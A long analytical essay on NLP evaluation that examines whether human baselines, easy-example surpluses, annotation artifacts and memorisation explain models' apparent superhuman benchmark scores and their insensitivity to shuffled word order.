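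### One person, a crowd and two sets of labels

A crowd can do better than one person, but how much better depends on the labels used for scoring. The new annotators' majority label differed from the official one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise is that a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

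The table compares crowds with RoBERTa-large, the larger version of the model. For the official labels, the crowd's answer is the majority of the 100 votes. For the new labels, it comes from a second crowd of 100 that labeled 200 random examples from each part.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Crowd, official labels | RoBERTa, official labels | Second crowd, new labels | RoBERTa, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
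| SNLI | 75.0 | 74.9 | 94 | 78.7 |
| MNLI | 68.2 | 67.4 | 86 | 63.5 |
| αNLI | 89.4 | 85.3 | 97 | 83.7 |

Measured against the official labels, which benchmarks use, a crowd of 100 people leads RoBERTa by less than a point on the disputed SNLI and MNLI pairs. The easy pairs therefore obscure almost no human lead on the disputed ones, and giving the disputed pairs more weight would lower both scores by about the same amount.

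With the new labels, the crowd leads by 15 points on the disputed SNLI pairs and 22 on the disputed MNLI pairs. Because disputed pairs make up only 15–16% of each development set, those leads would add just 2.4 and 3.7 points to the overall gap. If disputed and undisputed pairs counted equally, they would add 7.7 and 11.2 points. So a majority of easy pairs could hide a sizeable human lead, but only if the new labels replaced the official ones.

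The second crowd also has an unusual advantage because the new labels are the majority votes of 100 people recruited in the same way, so it is predicting the answers of a similar group. No single person does nearly as well, and GLUE's baseline, the majority vote of five people, falls in between. If 75% of people would choose one label and the rest another, a majority of five picks the popular label 90% of the time, but if people are evenly split, it does no better than chance.

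Researchers could settle the question for disputed pairs with the existing votes. They would use the votes of half of the 100 annotators to set each pair's label and difficulty group, then score the models against those labels, along with individuals and panels of five from the other half. They would need new votes for the undisputed pairs.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a similar design for other kinds of text annotation. It holds out one of three annotators and compares 13 language models with that person. In the studies with more reliable annotators, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that people disagreed about. The paper attributes much of this drop to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions rather than to errors by the models.

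### Pairs that are clear to people and hard for models

If people have a real advantage over models, it should appear on pairs that people agree on but models still get wrong. ANLI consists of such pairs. In one pair, the passage describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis is that he was the only person to warn them. The writer and both checkers chose contradiction, but the model chose neutral.

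In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist reviewed all 3,200 of ANLI's development pairs and disagreed with the official label on only 2–3%. This suggests that a careful expert could score about 97%, although the linguist was analyzing the reasons for each label, not taking a blind test. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on ANLI's test set even after training on ANLI, so humans probably led by more than 40 points.

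ANLI's examples were selected for this gap between people and models, so its size there doesn't show how common such pairs are in ordinary data. Nangia and Bowman's unanimous examples give a rough idea. BERT missed 3.6% of the unanimous pairs in one part of MNLI and 9.2% in the other, while people missed 1.5% and 0.8%. Pairs that were clear to people but hard for BERT were therefore a small minority of MNLI, and their rarity helped keep the overall gap small.

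This is the most defensible version of Elgaar and Amiri's suggestion, but it doesn't fit both of their measures of difficulty. The Schulte pair would count as easy under annotation entropy, because people agree about it. Balancing a test by entropy would add disputed pairs and make pairs like this one even rarer. The Schulte pair would count as hard under average loss, but so would any mislabeled pairs, and defining difficulty by a model's own errors is circular.

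### Weak human baselines

A low human baseline can put a model ahead of humans, which the mix of examples can't do by itself. Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline conservative. Their workers had to get only 65% of the practice examples right to qualify, and then labeled up to 500 test examples per task.

Experts can score higher than crowdworkers. Five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on CoLA, the grammar task, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. Using the students' score would raise the human GLUE average by about half a point, since CoLA is one of nine tasks. Similar gains on two more tasks would have erased the best model's 1.3-point lead in July 2019.

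Models also had far more training examples than people did. BERT learned QQP, the duplicate-question task, from 364,000 examples, while Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions for people that matched the task's labels. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on QQP fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below the human 80.4%. Its accuracy on MRPC also fell below the human score. People's poor results on these two tasks probably reflect unclear instructions more than a limit on human understanding.

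The human lead on GLUE depended heavily on how tasks were weighted. When Nangia and Bowman published their human baseline in May 2019, the best model trailed people by 3.2 points overall. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, so WNLI, where people led by 31 points, added 3.4 points to the human lead. On the other eight tasks together, the model was about level with people. WNLI has very few test examples, so nearly all of its contribution would have disappeared if GLUE had weighted every example equally instead.

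The later benchmark SuperGLUE has similar problems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that the best systems beat people on 6 of its 10 tasks, by as much as 7.8 points. But for six tasks, the human score came from only 100 test examples. With accuracy near 90%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's 3.4-point lead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, could easily be chance.

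They also found mistakes in the answers. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes, so a careful reader is marked wrong. Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have reduced some human scores.

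Two months before *HuCurl* appeared at a conference, their paper made a point close to Elgaar and Amiri's. It lists the mix of easy and hard examples as a cause of overestimated performance, and recommends balancing the mix and reporting accuracy by difficulty. The effect of the mix is less well documented than the faults in the baselines. The paper has no human scores for separate difficulty groups, so it doesn't establish that the mix contributed to the superhuman results.

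### Clues and leaked answers

Annotation artifacts can also help a model outscore people. When readers find a pair ambiguous, its wording may still reveal which label the writer intended. A model trained on thousands of pairs by the same writers can learn such clues, while a person with 20 practice examples mostly can't.

ChaosNLI offers some indirect evidence that fine-tuning teaches models a dataset's labeling habits. Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested nine models that had been fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, and on the MNLI part, all nine matched the official label more often than the new majority label. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on six Llama and Mistral models that had not been fine-tuned on these datasets. Five of the six matched the new labels more often, including the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, which matched 69.7% of the new labels and 64.0% of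 the official ones. However, on the SNLI part, all nine earlier models also matched the new labels more often, so learned labeling habits can't be the full explanation.

Newer models use these clues even without fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from the test pairs. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, which has fewer such clues. They then removed the nouns from 316 new pairs that other language models had written and human volunteers had confirmed. All eight models tested kept more of their performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written without its usual clues. These results come from sentences without nouns, so they don't measure how many points the clues add to an ordinary score.

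The new pairs also help rule out memorisation, since the models can't have seen them. Memorisation can raise scores a great deal on other tasks. Declerck and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 76% to below 2% on questions whose wording and answer were both absent from its training set.

For NLI, however, Madaan and colleagues found that overlap between the training text and the test sets barely affected scores. They trained two models from scratch, so they could search the training text for test examples. The overlap probably had little effect because it was mostly in the premises, which come from public sources. Nearly every ANLI example overlapped, so too few clean ones remained for a reliable comparison on that dataset.

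*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports a similar result for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The premises of about 72% of first-round ANLI pairs appeared in that data, compared with 21% for MNLI, but long hypotheses from either dataset rarely did. A model that has seen only the premise hasn't seen the question or its answer. The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run the same check.

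### Real improvement

A benchmark's test set is normally fixed, so its share of easy examples stays the same from one model to the next. The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 when the benchmark launched to 88.4 in July 2019. A majority of easy examples may have made those points easier to gain, but the rise must have come from changes in the models, whether they learned to understand language better or to exploit the tests.

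ANLI is a stricter check because clues in the hypothesis help much less on its hard examples. In 2020, Williams, Thrush and Kiela noted that the language model GPT-3 scored little better than chance on ANLI. By 2024, the largest models that Madaan and colleagues tested were approaching 70% on the third and hardest round. The table shows some of the November 2026 results from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, with ANLI scores averaged over the three rounds.

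| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

RoBERTa had trained on each dataset (in a smaller version for MNLI), while the other models answered from a short instruction with no examples. Qwen3.8-27B scores only about a point above RoBERTa on MNLI but 19 points above it on ANLI, so much of the difference in ability shows up only on the harder set. The gap on MNLI is small partly because most of its examples are easy and partly because some of its labels are disputed.

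Grok 4.7 has the best ANLI score and one of the worst MNLI scores. It was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it was tested on just 400 examples per task, so its exact scores are uncertain. But difficulty does not easily explain the large drop on MNLI. More likely, Grok applies a different standard from MNLI's annotators for what counts as neutral or contradictory, a difference that fine-tuning would have corrected.

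Disputed pairs have not become easier for models in the same way. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on ChaosNLI before and after they reasoned about each pair. After reasoning, the models scored 75–78% on the SNLI part and 61–69% on the MNLI part. If these scores are based on the new majority labels, as seems likely, RoBERTa did about as well in 2020, with 78.7% and 63.5%. Reasoning raised accuracy for all seven models on SNLI but lowered it for five of them on MNLI.

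Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MNLI errors and found some ambiguity in each. In one, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, and 69 of 100 annotators agreed, but the other 31 chose neutral, as the model did. However, the examples printed in the paper come from ChaosNLI, and if all 40 did, the way that dataset was built guaranteed the ambiguity.

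People probably still do better than models on pairs like ANLI's. If an expert would score 97% there, Qwen3.8-27B is about 22 points behind. If 5% of MNLI's pairs were like these, which is in line with BERT's error rates on the unanimous pairs, the human lead on them would add only about one point to the overall gap on MNLI. The easy majority does hide that lead, but current models' high scores don't depend on easy pairs, since the same model gets three quarters of ANLI right, where there is no easy majority.

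## What the word-shuffling experiments measured

The second finding Elgaar and Amiri wanted to explain is that models often keep their answer when the input's words are shuffled. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, published in 2020 and 2021, of fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The studies shuffled different amounts of text and used different measures, so their headline percentages aren't directly comparable.

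### A hundred shuffles of each pair

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI in normal word order. They then made 100 shuffled copies of each test pair, reordering the premise and hypothesis separately so that no word kept its original position. They left out pairs with very short sentences, which have too few possible orders.

In one pair, the premise is "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants", and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". RoBERTa correctly predicted entailment. It made the same prediction when the words in both sentences were shuffled and the hypothesis read "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

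A model that treated shuffled sentences as meaningless would always answer "neutral". One that failed to interpret them might guess. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would give every shuffled copy the same answer as the original.

Let $r_i$ be the share of pair $i$'s 100 shuffled copies that a model labels correctly. Sinha and colleagues summarised these shares with four measures:

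- **Maximum accuracy** is the share of pairs with at least one correct copy, so $r_i > 0$.
- **Random-baseline accuracy** is the share of pairs with $r_i > 1/3$.
- $P^c$ is the average of $r_i$ over pairs that the model got right in normal order.
- $P^f$ is the average of $r_i$ over pairs that the model got wrong in normal order but right in at least one shuffled copy.

The table compares RoBERTa-large's results on MNLI with those expected from random guessing and from a bag-of-words model with the same 90.6% accuracy when the words are in normal order.

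| Measure (%) | RoBERTa | Bag of words | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum accuracy | 98.7 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| Random-baseline accuracy | 79.4 | 90.6 | about 48 |
| $P^c$ | 70.7 | 100 | 33 |
| $P^f$ | 38.3 | 0 | 33 |

The 98.7% figure in the paper's abstract is the most striking, but it is weak evidence about word order. A model guessing at random among three labels would be wrong 100 times in a row with probability $(2/3)^{100}$, or about two in a billion billion, so it would beat RoBERTa on this measure. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could reach 98.7% accuracy this way in practice, because picking out the successful shuffle requires knowing the correct label.

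$P^c$, the share of shuffled copies a model gets right when it was right about the pair in normal order, is more useful. RoBERTa's $P^c$ was about 70.7%, far more than guessing would give. RoBERTa still changed its answer on nearly three in ten of these copies, so it wasn't a bag-of-words model.

$P^f$ slightly overstates the average for the missed pairs because it leaves out those with no correct shuffled copies. Including them lowers the average to between 33% and 38%, close to guessing. Combining the missed pairs with the rest gives RoBERTa an ordinary accuracy of about 67% on shuffled MNLI, compared with 90.6% in normal order. By this estimate, it kept about 59% of its advantage over guessing.

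Older and weaker networks behaved more like bag-of-words models. InferSent, a pre-BERT model, had a $P^c$ of 84.2% but an accuracy of 65.8% with words in normal order. The effect also appeared in Chinese, where RoBERTa had a $P^c$ of 72.6% on an NLI dataset.

RoBERTa was also confident when it labeled shuffled pairs correctly, usually giving most of the probability to one label. If those correct labels had been lucky guesses, the probabilities would likely have been more evenly spread.

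### Two experts on shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two NLI experts, one of them a linguist. RoBERTa had labeled half of the pairs correctly in their normal word order and the other half incorrectly.

| | All 200 pairs | RoBERTa right in normal order | RoBERTa wrong in normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 58.1 | 64.9 | 51.5 |
| Second expert | 37.8 | 41.1 | 34.9 |

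For this test, Sinha and colleagues chose only shuffled copies that RoBERTa had labeled correctly, so its score was 100% by design. The paper still concludes that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa.

A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's average over all shuffles. On an even mix of the two kinds of pair, RoBERTa would score about $(70.7 + 38.3)/2 = 54.5\%$, between the two experts' scores and within the first expert's margin of error of about 7 points. This comparison isn't perfect, because the shuffles that RoBERTa got right may also have been easier for people.

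The experiment shows that shuffled NLI is hard for people, but it doesn't establish that RoBERTa is better at it. Two experts are also too few to set a human baseline, especially when their scores differ by 20 points. In a study that Sinha and colleagues cite, untrained crowdworkers scored about 35% on NLI pairs damaged in various ways, roughly what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

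### One shuffled sentence in each GLUE example

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT on GLUE. For each model, they kept only examples that it answered correctly and balanced the two possible labels, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words in one sentence of each example and left the rest intact.

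Their word-order sensitivity score is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses:

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b}$$

Here $p$ is accuracy after shuffling and $b$ is the accuracy from guessing. A score of 0 means that shuffling has no effect on accuracy, and a score of 1 means that accuracy falls to chance. On QQP, the duplicate-question task, accuracy after shuffling was 83.19%, so

$$s = \frac{100 - 83.19}{100 - 50} = 0.34$$

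The table shows averages across the three models. Its last column comes from a separate test in which Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns instead of shuffling the whole sentence.

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 50.7 | 0.99 | 71.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 83.2 | 0.34 | 86.9 |
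| MRPC (paraphrases) | 83.9 | 0.32 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.0 | 0.32 | 97.8 |
| QNLI (matching answers to questions) | 89.4 | 0.21 | 94.3 |

CoLA's score of 0.99 reflects a success, since the models called nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical. Accuracy fell to about 50% only because the scoring kept the original labels, half of which were "grammatical". The same pretrained models can therefore detect scrambled word order when the fine-tuning task requires it.

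On the other tasks, the right answer to a shuffled example is less clear. Pham and colleagues argue that a model that understood language would reject the input, for example by answering "not duplicate" on QQP. But a person given a jumbled question might reasonably try to work out what the writer meant.

We can apply the same formula to Sinha and colleagues' results. RoBERTa's $P^c$ of 70.7% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%, corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.44, which is between those of QQP and RTE. This probably overstates MNLI's sensitivity relative to the GLUE tasks in the table, because Sinha and colleagues shuffled both sentences instead of one.

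The percentages in Pham and colleagues' table apply only to examples that the models had first answered correctly. Across the five tasks other than CoLA, the models averaged about 86% accuracy on the full data and kept at least 75% of their correct answers after shuffling. Pham and colleagues multiply these figures to estimate that models can correctly label at least 65% of all examples when the words of one sentence are in random order.

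### The cues that survived shuffling

Pham and colleagues looked for the cues that models used in place of order on SST-2 and QNLI, the tasks with the lowest sensitivity.

The sentences in SST-2 come from film reviews. The researchers took the sentences that RoBERTa labeled correctly in all five shuffled versions and found the most important word in each by hiding words and measuring the change in the model's confidence. About 57% of these words appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The sentence was always positive when the word was positive, and it was negative 94.4% of the time when the word was negative. A sentence containing "thrilling" is probably praise wherever the word appears.

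On QNLI, RoBERTa relied on words that appear in both the question and the passage. Of its 144 attention heads, the components that connect words with one another, 15 matched similar words across the two texts regardless of position. Switching off those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. Word matching therefore accounted for about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

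Word matching can mislead a model even when a sentence is grammatical. In one passage, a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme. When Pham and colleagues changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still classified the passage as answering it, with 99% confidence.

### Training on shuffled text

Sinha also led a study of whether word order matters during pretraining, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021). The team pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence, then fine-tuned and tested it on normal text. Because the test sentences were intact, the study did not measure whether a model notices shuffled input.

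The model pretrained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one pretrained on normal text across six GLUE tasks and PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.6% on MNLI and from 94.5% to 89.7% on PAWS.

The model could still learn about order from the fine-tuning examples. RoBERTa gets word order from position embeddings, which are learned numbers that mark each word's place in the input. A version without them scored only 63.4% on MNLI and 57.2% on PAWS. When the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning data, accuracy on test sentences in normal order barely fell on QQP and QNLI, but fell much more on RTE, CoLA and PAWS.

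Tests without fine-tuning showed a larger loss. In one, the model had to give the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, in sentences where another noun came between the verb and its subject. The model with normal pretraining was 91.2% accurate and the model pretrained on shuffled text was 59.0% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) later found that the shuffled model's internal representations were considerably worse at capturing every type of grammatical relation it tested. Fixed phrases such as "up to" were among the hardest for this model, although they were among the easiest for a normal one.

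In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that shuffled pretraining doesn't remove all information about word order. They gave a simple classifier the shuffled model's representations of two words from a normal sentence and trained it to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the normal model and 50.2% for the model without position embeddings.

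Part of the reason was that the 2021 study shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split the uncommon ones into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed in order, which gave the model many short stretches of correctly ordered text. Some neighbouring words also end up side by side again by chance, especially in short sentences. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces instead of whole words for a smaller model, traces of order remained, because certain words tend to occur in sentences of certain lengths.

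They also tested the shuffled model on harder tasks. The average loss was under 2 points on two of them but much larger on most of the others. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, which removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing. In a similar puzzle, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs word order to know who explained the theory and therefore who "he" is. So the small loss on GLUE depends on which tasks GLUE includes as well as on what the model learned.

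*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found a similar tolerance at a later stage of training. Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with some or all of the words shuffled. On normal benchmarks, the version trained on fully shuffled instructions sometimes beat the one trained on intact instructions. The model had already learned from ordinary text, so the result shows only that it didn't need well-formed instructions during fine-tuning.

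### Large language models on shuffled text

Newer language models also keep some of their accuracy on shuffled NLI without fine-tuning on the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports how much above-chance performance six models kept on MNLI after researchers shuffled both sentences, either word by word or in three-word blocks.

| Model | Single words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled |
|---|---|---|
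| OLMo 3 32B | 52% | 72% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42% | 55% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32% | 50% |

OLMo 3 32B kept 52%, which means its accuracy fell from 89.3% to about 62%. All six models kept less than the 59% we estimated for RoBERTa in 2021. This difference may not be meaningful, because the studies used different shuffling rules and the newer one corrected for models' tendency to favour one label on damaged text. But there is no sign that newer models are less sensitive to word order on this task.

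Other studies leave the question intact and shuffle only the supporting text. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), researchers gave models two facts needed to answer a question, and shuffling the words in those facts barely affected the answers.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with reasoning that a model had produced earlier. In one comparison, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 84.2% with it intact and 69.6% with its words shuffled. The shuffled reasoning therefore produced 57% of the gain from intact reasoning. Wikipedia passages on the same topic produced almost no gain, so words related to the subject were not enough.

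When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead of the explanation, the models needed much longer unbroken stretches of text to recover their accuracy. The models' ability to handle a jumbled explanation therefore didn't extend to all jumbled text. An NLI pair is more like the question, because its sentences define the problem.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled all the words in models' own reasoning and made them answer immediately.

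| Model | Maths, intact | Maths, shuffled | Programming, intact | Programming, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 63.5 | 27.2 |

The maths problems come from AIME 2025, a competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The reasoning usually contains that number, so a model may only need to find it among the shuffled words. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. Code has to be in the right order to work, and on the programming problems OLMo scored 0.3% with shuffled reasoning and 7.6% with none. The high maths scores are therefore weak evidence that models can understand scrambled sentences.

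### Ignoring order or reconstructing it

A model can keep its answer after shuffling for two reasons. It may not use word order, as when it only matches words between a question and a passage. Or it may normally use word order, but work out from the shuffled words what the sentence probably said. Accuracy on shuffled text can't distinguish these explanations, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

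Intact sentences are a better test of whether a model ignores word order or reconstructs it. A model that ignores order must treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" alike, while one that can reconstruct order has no reason to confuse them, since neither sentence needs repair. Pham and colleagues' noun swaps are close to this test, and the models usually gave the same answers after the swap. Together with the word-matching attention heads, this makes ignoring order the better explanation for much of the result on QNLI. However, some swapped sentences were absurd, such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", and a careful reader might also assume a mistake and mentally correct it.

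Sinha and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa was partly reconstructing the shuffled sentences in their NLI experiment. It was right more often when a shuffled copy kept more of the original neighbouring words together, although it was still right about 66% of the time when very few stayed together. It also did better when words had neighbours of the usual grammatical type, such as a noun near an adjective, a pattern the older networks didn't show. But a model could also benefit from familiar neighbours by recognising short phrases, without reconstructing the sentence.

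A more direct test is to ask a model to restore the original order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These expressions have only one correct order, whereas a scrambled sentence often has several acceptable ones. Twelve models were given every possible scrambling of each expression. Without step-by-step reasoning, they restored 12–31% of the scrambled expressions, while a random choice among the other 23 orders would be right about 4% of the time. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%, but helped most of the other models much less.

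The models often explained what an expression meant but failed to put its characters in order. So a model can get the meaning from scrambled text without fully restoring its order, at least for well-known expressions. Ordinary sentences are harder to restore because they are longer and their wording is rarely fixed. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), a model trained to unscramble sentences restored 23% of short ones exactly but only 1% of longer ones, though exact matching counts other acceptable orders as failures.

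Researchers can also look for reconstruction inside a model. *Word Form Matters* (2025) scrambled the letters in words and compared a model's internal representation of each scrambled word with that of the original. The two became more similar from layer to layer, which suggests that the model was gradually recovering the word's meaning. A similar comparison between shuffled and normal sentences could help show whether models reconstruct word order in NLI.

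As Sinha and colleagues discuss in their pretraining study, given only shuffled words, a model can at best recover their most likely order, which may not be the one the writer intended. For example, it would probably reconstruct "the man bit the dog" as "the dog bit the man."

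## Whether easy examples explain word-order insensitivity

A surplus of easy examples can explain word-order insensitivity only if easy examples are mostly order-redundant, meaning that their labels can be determined from their words in any order. In an order-dependent example, the words alone are not enough to determine the label. Being easy and being order-redundant are different properties. These invented NLI pairs, each with its premise first, show all four combinations of easy or hard with order-redundant or order-dependent.

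| | Order-redundant | Order-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "A boy is eating an apple." "A child is eating fruit." (entailment) | "The nurse thanked the pilot." "The pilot thanked the nurse." (neutral) |
| Hard | "A septuagenarian composed the sonata in 1795." "The composer was born after 1750." (contradiction) | "The tenant whom the landlord sued had already sued the plumber." "The tenant sued the landlord." (neutral) |

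To label the sonata pair, a reader has to know what "septuagenarian" means and work out that a septuagenarian in 1795 was born no later than 1725. But a reader who saw the words in jumbled order would need the same knowledge and could reach the same label. In both order-dependent pairs, swapping the two people in the hypothesis changes the label to entailment.

A surplus of easy examples affects the share of correct answers that stay correct after the words are shuffled in the same way as it affects overall accuracy. It raises that share only if correct answers on easy examples are more likely to stay correct than those on hard ones.

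### Pairs that are easy for people but depend on order

Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, showed people sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy", hid them, then asked questions such as "Did the boy kick the ball?" Only the word order gives the answer. For single short sentences, the majority answer among three people was right 92.8% of the time, and 86.9% of the time when the correct answer was no. Most people evidently find these sentences easy.

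When the researchers added two unrelated clauses to each sentence, accuracy on the "no" questions fell to 67.3%. The questions became harder, but their answers depended on word order exactly as much as before, so difficulty and order dependence can change separately.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a much larger set of order-dependent pairs for paraphrase detection. They swapped words or phrases of the same type within real sentences and used a language model to keep the results that sounded natural. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people then judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. Individual judgments matched the majority 92% of the time for pairs made from QQP, the duplicate-question dataset, and 95% for pairs made from Wikipedia. For their experiments, they kept only pairs on which at least four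 people agreed.

These pairs are easy when difficulty is measured by annotation entropy but very hard when it is measured by a model's errors. After training on QQP, BERT scored 90.5% on QQP but only 33.5% on the pairs made from QQP questions.

The two measures of difficulty in *HuCurl* therefore lead to different predictions. Balancing a dataset by entropy would remove pairs like these and add disputed ones, such as the ChaosNLI pair that split annotators evenly over whether a person gliding with a parachute "is falling to safety". Word order doesn't settle that dispute, which is about what the scene implies. A surplus of low-entropy examples is a poor explanation for word-order insensitivity, but a surplus of examples with low average loss might still explain it if high-loss examples tend to depend on word order.

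### Shuffling harder examples

ANLI can test the loss-based version, because people wrote its examples to fool a model and other people confirmed the labels. If hard examples depend more on word order, shuffling the words should reduce performance more on ANLI than on MNLI.

The results suggest that easy examples explain word-order insensitivity. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in normal order. RoBERTa still labeled 71% of the shuffled copies correctly on MNLI, but only 39%, 47% and 48% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing would give 33%.

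Pham and colleagues found the same pattern with their sensitivity score, which reaches 1 when accuracy falls to chance. RoBERTa scored 0.63 on ANLI and between 0.18 and 0.38 on the GLUE tasks other than CoLA. Averaged over three models, the scores on those GLUE tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.49. Sensitivity to swapping two nouns was also higher on ANLI, at 0.39, than on the same GLUE tasks, where it was at most 0.28.

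These numbers, taken at face value, give a rough estimate of how much MNLI's easy examples contribute to RoBERTa's insensitivity to word order. Suppose that 10% of MNLI is hard, as in the count by Cosma and colleagues, and that RoBERTa would keep 45% of its correct answers on those examples after shuffling, as it did on ANLI. It would then have to keep about 74% on the rest to average 71%. If hard examples made up half the test, the average would be about 59%. The surplus of easy examples would therefore account for roughly 11 of the 37 points by which RoBERTa's 71% exceeds guessing, and the other 26 would remain.

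Even this may overstate the effect of difficulty, because several other things could have lowered the ANLI figures. Sinha and colleagues had trained their model only on MNLI. It scored 46% on ANLI's first round and 27% on each of the other two, which is worse than guessing. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky, and lucky answers would be less likely to stay correct after the words were shuffled.

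Pham and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including ANLI in the training data, but their model still scored only 51%. We can estimate how much luck might matter. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among $n$ labels. If its accuracy is $A$, the lucky share of its correct answers is

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - A}{(n-1)A}$$

If shuffling turns every lucky answer into a fresh guess, those answers have a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity $s'$ of the answers the model really knew then follows from the measured sensitivity $s$:

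$$s' = \frac{s - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

The table applies this correction to the published results for RoBERTa.

| Task | Accuracy | Measured sensitivity | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 51.2 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| SST-2 | 94.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| MRPC | 87.3 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| RTE | 72.2 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

After the correction, sensitivity to word order on ANLI is barely higher than on SST-2, where a single word like "thrilling" often reveals the label. The correction is probably too strong. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, scored 30% on ANLI's second round, which is about chance, yet it kept 62% of its correct answers after shuffling. A model that reacts to particular words can be right by luck and still give the same answer after shuffling. The true sensitivity on ANLI is likely between 0.30 and 0.63.

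The two studies also differ on which round is most sensitive to word order. When we convert Sinha and colleagues' results to the scale used by Pham and colleagues, the first round is the most sensitive (0.91, against 0.80 and 0.78). In Pham and colleagues' results, it is the least sensitive (0.55, against 0.68 and 0.67). This may be partly because one team shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis, while the other shuffled a single sentence.

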